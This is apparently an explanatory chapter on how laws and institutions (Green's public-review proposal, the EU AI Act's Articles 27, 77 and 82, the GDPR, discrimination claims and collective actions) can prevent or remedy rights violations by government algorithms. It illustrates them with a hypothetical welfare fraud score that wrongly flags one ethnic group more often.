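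Claimants have the same rights whether the rule is a mistake or a policy, but an overseer needs to know which it is. The simplest way to find out is to show the director the rule's effect and set a date for an answer. The director can correct a mistake, but if the director defends the rule, the overseer needs help from someone the director has to obey.

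## Preventing and remedying violations that a reviewer cannot stop

If the director of a benefits agency defends an unlawful rule, a caseworker can protect a few claimants from it but cannot change it. A legislature can forbid the system before anyone uses it, and an authority or a court can order changes later. But they need information that no single file contains, and often act only when someone brings them a case.

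### How oversight can legitimise a flawed system

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Ten of the 41 concern American risk tools that Green chose for being controversial, so the sample is not random. But none of the 41 requires an agency to test, before launch, whether its staff can oversee the system.

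Green argues that these policies can do harm because a promise of human oversight calms public objections to an algorithm without removing its faults, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad one. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its job-centre algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with those doubts. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes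 some sentences, and then it has to be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion cannot make it.

Green does not show how many systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human reviewer. The claim that people can rarely oversee algorithms also looks too broad now, since the law students who checked default judgments caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. But part of the argument holds however good reviewers are. Perfect reviewers would only ensure that a system applied its rule accurately, and if that rule violates rights, their success makes it harder for critics to argue for dropping the system. Our agency could publish excellent results from its planted-error tests while its software wrongly flagged honest claimants in one ethnic group 2.8 times as often as everyone else.

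### Making the agency justify the system first

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it for high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first check whether the system's use crosses a red line, which no level of accuracy could make acceptable. Green counts police facial recognition among such uses. If it doesn't, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Where it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if research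 shows that it improves their decisions.

Our agency uses the same score to choose which of 100,000 claims to open and to help caseworkers decide whether to stop somebody's rent money. Choosing claims is mostly a matter of prediction, but stopping the money requires judgment about that person. Green's scheme could therefore allow the agency to use the score for choosing claims but require it to hide the score from caseworkers.

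If the agency plans for people to work with the algorithm, it would also need experimental evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because they are cheap to recruit, and then the staff who would use the system. The agency would have to explain how it will monitor the staff's use of the system after launch.

Green models public review in local government on an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, and the City Council approves or rejects the request after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is a weaker check because the agency still makes the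 decision, although a court can ask whether it took the comments seriously.

### Impact assessments and bans in the EU

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks occur. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database that is generally open to the public.

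This looks like a weaker version of Green's written justification. The agency has to describe its oversight but does not have to show that it works, and nobody has to approve the assessment. Under the Act, a deployer can be fined €15 million for breaching its duties under Article 26 but not for breaching Article 27, so any penalty for breaching Article 27 depends on national law.

The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when, for example, an organisation systematically profiles people and bases decisions with legal effects on the results. The organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so the assessment is well suited to intrusive systems such as SyRI. If the organisation concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the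 processing.

But the organisation itself judges how much risk remains. Our agency could list its caseworkers as a safeguard, decide that the remaining risk is low and consult nobody, which is the kind of false comfort Green warns about. Levitina would make this harder by requiring the assessment to cover the reviewers' qualifications and performance. Lazcoz and de Hert want the assessment to continue throughout the system's life, so that the organisation has evidence of whether its human intervention is meaningful.

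The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets an organisation reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire. This avoids duplicate work, but organisations may copy answers about personal data and overlook other rights, such as a claimant's right to have someone consider their circumstances.

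A ban avoids the problem of safeguards that exist only on paper. For example, the AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, and no assessment or reviewer can make that lawful. Lawmakers can extend the list of banned practices, and in 2026 they added systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026.

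Lawmakers have to describe a banned practice in advance, but fraud scoring can be lawful in one agency and discriminatory in another. The ban on social scoring might cover an agency that cut people's benefits because of their behaviour on social media. It probably would not cover a score based on wages, even if its errors affected some groups far more than others.

| Measure | Who starts it | Must anyone show that reviewers are effective? | Who can stop the launch |
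|---|---|---|---|
| Green's proposal | The agency | Yes, with experiments | An elected body, or the agency itself after public comment |
| Article 27 assessment | The deployer | No | Only the deployer, since nobody else has to approve it |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation using the data | Not expressly | The data protection authority, if it learns of the risk |
| Ban | The legislature | No, since oversight is no defence | The authority that enforces the ban |

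### Cost, delay and self-assessment

Agencies can fairly object that testing before launch is slow and expensive. In our agency, investigating 500 claims thoroughly and running a full set of planted errors would take about 720 hours, nearly as long as a year of ordinary review.

Delay also does harm. Each month without the software, the agency misses about 333 overpayments that the software would have flagged correctly, and spares about 83 people a wrong flag. If a wrongful suspension is three times as bad as an overpayment, a month's delay does 333 units of harm and prevents 250, even if nobody would have checked the flags. These figures assume that the agency would otherwise catch none of these overpayments, and they leave out discrimination. The harm from a delay also ends once the software is in use, whereas a bad rule can do harm for years. Still, the figures are a good reason to give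 public review a deadline and, as Green proposes, to require it only for high-stakes systems.

Self-assessment is a more serious weakness, because the agency that wants the software also writes the case for it. The officials who misled others about Robodebt could presumably have written a persuasive impact assessment. An independent body should therefore check the evidence and see the specification and the legal advice.

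Democratic approval does not solve this either. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI legislation that the court in The Hague later found unlawful. Most voters will never belong to the minority that a system burdens, so majority approval is weak evidence that the minority's rights are safe.

### Counting errors by group

Once a system is running, the agency that uses it has the best chance of finding unequal effects because it has the records. *Keeping an Eye on AI* assigns the task of comparing groups to overseers in its systemic layer, who can also have the system redesigned or retrained.

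An analyst at our agency would first need to know each claimant's ethnicity. The law treats ethnicity as sensitive data, and many agencies do not record it. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has let deployers use such data, but only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, such as anonymised records, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside researcher could therefore probably see the analyst's totals but not the records behind them.

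With that information, the analyst could find the gap fairly cheaply. The agency already knows that its software flagged 2,000 of 20,000 claims in Group A and 3,000 of 80,000 in Group B. It does not know how many flags were wrong, so the analyst has 200 from each group thoroughly investigated, which takes about 400 hours. If 40 of each 200 turn out to be wrong, then:

Group A: 2,000 × 20% ÷ 20,000 = 2.0 wrong flags per 100 claims

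Group B: 3,000 × 20% ÷ 80,000 = 0.75 wrong flags per 100 claims

The ratio is about 2.7, slightly below the true figure of 2.8, because the analyst doesn't know which claims are honest and so divides by all of them. With samples of this size, the margin of error runs from about 1.8 to 3.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Somebody then has to act on the result. Before launch, the agency could commit to a threshold for action. If wrong flags were more than 1.5 times as common in one group as in another, the director would have 30 days to correct the difference or justify it in writing. If the director did neither, the agency would stop using the software. The 1.5 threshold would keep the director from delaying indefinitely by commissioning more analysis, though it would have no legal meaning.

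All this depends on the agency wanting to know whether its decisions discriminate. Article 4a expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, and an agency that never checks can truthfully say that it has no evidence of discrimination.

### What rights bodies can obtain under Article 77

Equality bodies and data protection authorities can look for violations even when an agency does not. Article 77 of the AI Act gives national bodies that enforce fundamental rights under EU law access to information and documents produced under the Act, if they need them for their work. If the documents do not settle whether someone has breached those rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

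Under the 2026 amendments, a rights body requests documents from the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. This may help an equality body that has no technical staff and does not know what to ask for, but it also adds an intermediary that may be slow or short of money. The European Parliament and Council preserved any power a rights body has under other laws to demand information directly, so a body with strong national powers loses little.

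Under Article 77, an equality body can only obtain evidence for a complaint, a court case or a request to a stronger authority; it cannot stop the agency's software. It also needs a reason to look at this agency rather than hundreds of others. If the agency has never compared error rates, the file will contain no comparison, and the equality body will have to ask for a test.

ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by a civil society organisation, says that lawmakers rejected some of the most dangerous changes but rolled back protections for fundamental rights. The effect on the remedies considered here is more mixed, because rights bodies must go through more steps to get the documents but deployers have gained a lawful way to measure discrimination.

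### Article 82 and systems that comply with the Act

Article 82 is the part of the AI Act that best fits violation by design. It covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.

The market surveillance authority first needs sufficient reason to think that a system poses a risk, which under Article 79 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) can be a risk to fundamental rights. It must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to risks for vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the system does comply, the authority consults the relevant rights body. If the authority then finds that the risk remains, it must require the provider or deployer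 to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, and can set a deadline.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change Article 82. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 82* page. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*. But the high-risk rules start only in December 2027, or as late as August 2030 for software that a public body already uses, so an authority that used Article 82 before those rules apply would invite a legal challenge.

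Article 82 does not mention switching a system off, but that would presumably be an appropriate measure if no smaller change would remove the risk. The authority must report its finding to the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified. This may discourage a cautious authority from acting on a disputed question of discrimination, especially as the article does not say how large a risk has to be. The authority may also belong to the same government as the agency it is investigating.

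A supplier might argue that it examined its score for bias, as the Act requires, and reasonably judged the gap acceptable. If the authority disagreed with that judgment, it could treat the system as non-compliant. Even if the authority accepted that the supplier had complied, it could still order a change under Article 82.

### Explanations, complaints and appeals

A claimant cannot use Article 82 directly. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think that someone has breached the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the claimant to a decision or a reply. It also refers only to breaches of the Act, so it is unclear whether it covers complaints about a system that complies but still does harm. The authority could still treat such a complaint as a reason to start an evaluation.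 A complaint under the GDPR is stronger, because the claimant can go to court if the data protection authority does not deal with it or report on its progress within three months.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether or not a caseworker was really involved, unlike the special protections for solely automated decisions. The cleaner whose wages the software counted twice could learn that the agency had recorded €1,800 for March, and use a payslip to show the error.

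The explanation would not reveal how often the software is wrong about other people. Levitina doubts whether information about a single decision helps someone judge whether it was fair. A gap between groups supports that doubt, because the reasons in each file may look sensible even when the gap exists. If the software wrongly flags a claimant and a caseworker then clears them, the claimant may have no right to an explanation, because the agency made no adverse decision.

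The GDPR lets people contest some automated decisions, and a benefit claimant can usually also appeal under national law. Either route can restore a payment. But Green objects that human review on request puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for it.

Suppose our caseworkers catch half of the wrong flags in each group, so that 200 honest claimants in Group A and 300 in Group B lose their benefits. All who appeal win, but only 5% of those in Group A appeal, compared with 10% in Group B, perhaps because fewer people in Group A speak the language well.

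| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 18,000 | 76,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 200 | 300 |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 30 |
| Wrongful suspensions left in place | 190 | 270 |

The appeals help 40 people and leave 460 without their money. They also understate the discrimination. Per honest claimant, wrongful suspensions are 2.8 times as common in Group A, but successful appeals are only 1.4 times as common. A director who used appeals to monitor fairness would see half the true ratio. Even if all 500 people appealed and won, the same software would produce about as many wrongful suspensions the following year.

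### Discrimination claims, collective actions and compensation

A discrimination claim can challenge the practice itself. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the agency must then prove that there was none. Reliable figures showing a ratio of 2.7 would probably shift the burden, but they are difficult to get. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right under EU law to see the employer's information about the person it hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it in court. An agency that refuses to release its error rates takes a similar risk.

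A court that finds the practice unlawful can do far more than one that corrects a single suspension, although national law determines what changes it can order. But the agency may pay the arrears and try to end the case before a ruling, even if the claimant wants one, as the Australian government did in a case about a Robodebt debt.

Organisations are less likely than individuals to drop a case in return for a settlement. Civil society groups were among the claimants whose lawsuit ended SyRI, and they did not have to find someone it had wrongly flagged. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, and each member state can decide whether such organisations may also act without being asked. An EU directive on representative actions lets approved bodies sue on behalf of consumers, and lawmakers have added the AI Act to the laws it covers. But the directive applies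 to traders, so it could help a bank's customers but probably not people on benefits, who depend on whatever collective procedure their country offers.

Collective action also gives the agency a much stronger financial reason to fix the software. If each of the 500 people who wrongly lost their benefits is entitled to €2,000, and only the 40 who appealed claim compensation, the agency pays €80,000. If an organisation can claim for all 500, the agency pays €1 million.

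The AI Act gives people no right to compensation. The GDPR does, for financial and other harm. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a claimant must have suffered damage from the breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Compensation under discrimination law varies between countries. Under both the GDPR and discrimination law, compensation may arrive years after the person needed the money.

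A regulator can sometimes penalise the practice without waiting for victims to sue. Lazcoz and de Hert cite a €2.6 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on the food delivery platform Foodinho in 2021, partly for using discriminatory algorithms to manage its riders. But a fine goes to the state, so riders who had lost work would still have to claim compensation themselves.

### Who could close the gap at the benefits agency?

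Suppose our agency launches a new fraud score in 2028, after the high-risk rules take effect, and the points it adds for irregular wages cause most of the gap between the two groups.

| Remedy | Could it reveal the gap? | Could it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes, if the agency tries the score on old claims and compares groups | Only if the director acts on it |
| Public review as Green proposes | Yes, if the report gives wrong-flag rates for each group | Yes, by refusing approval |
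| The agency's analyst | Yes | Only through the director or a trigger set in advance |
| Equality body using Article 77 | Yes, from existing figures or a test | No, but it can take the evidence further |
| Authority using Article 82 | Yes, through its evaluation | Yes |
| Explanation or individual appeal | No | No |
| Complaint under Article 85 | It can prompt someone to look | No |
| Discrimination or collective claim | Yes, if the agency has to produce its figures | Yes, if the court rules against the practice |

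Before launch, the supplier correctly reports that 80% of flags are right in each group. The agency copies this into its Article 27 assessment under discrimination. A public review would help only if someone on the council or in a claimants' organisation knew to ask how many honest people the software wrongly flags in each group. A regulator could make this much more likely by including the question in the template.

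After six months, investigators have checked 200 flags from each group, and the analyst finds the gap. The investigators' notes show that irregular wages cause many of the errors, and that checking payslips before flagging would remove most of them. The director now has reason to think that the system presents a risk to fundamental rights, so Article 26 requires the agency to report the risk and suspend use of the score. Nobody needs to go to court if the director does both, adds the payslip check and has the analyst repeat the count.

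Even if the director decides that the gap is acceptable, an equality body that knows to ask for the analyst's report can obtain it under Article 77 and take it to the market surveillance authority. The authority can then order the payslip check. If the check didn't reduce the gap enough, the authority could order the agency to stop using the score.

Violations are least likely to be prevented or remedied if nobody counts the cases, because claimants win their appeals one at a time and each successful appeal looks like an isolated mistake. An advice charity might notice that most of the people who come to it about irregular wages belong to the same ethnic group. This would give the equality body a reason to investigate, though it would not prove discrimination, because the charity's clients are not a representative sample.

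Closing the gap does not depend on the caseworkers' skill at any stage, but only they can look at a payslip before the money stops, and in this example they spare 500 people a wrongful suspension. They can also record why each flag was wrong. If a caseworker writes "irregular wages, payslip matches the claim" on dozens of files, the analyst can use those notes to find the cause, even if the caseworker knows nothing about discrimination law or the claimants' ethnicity.
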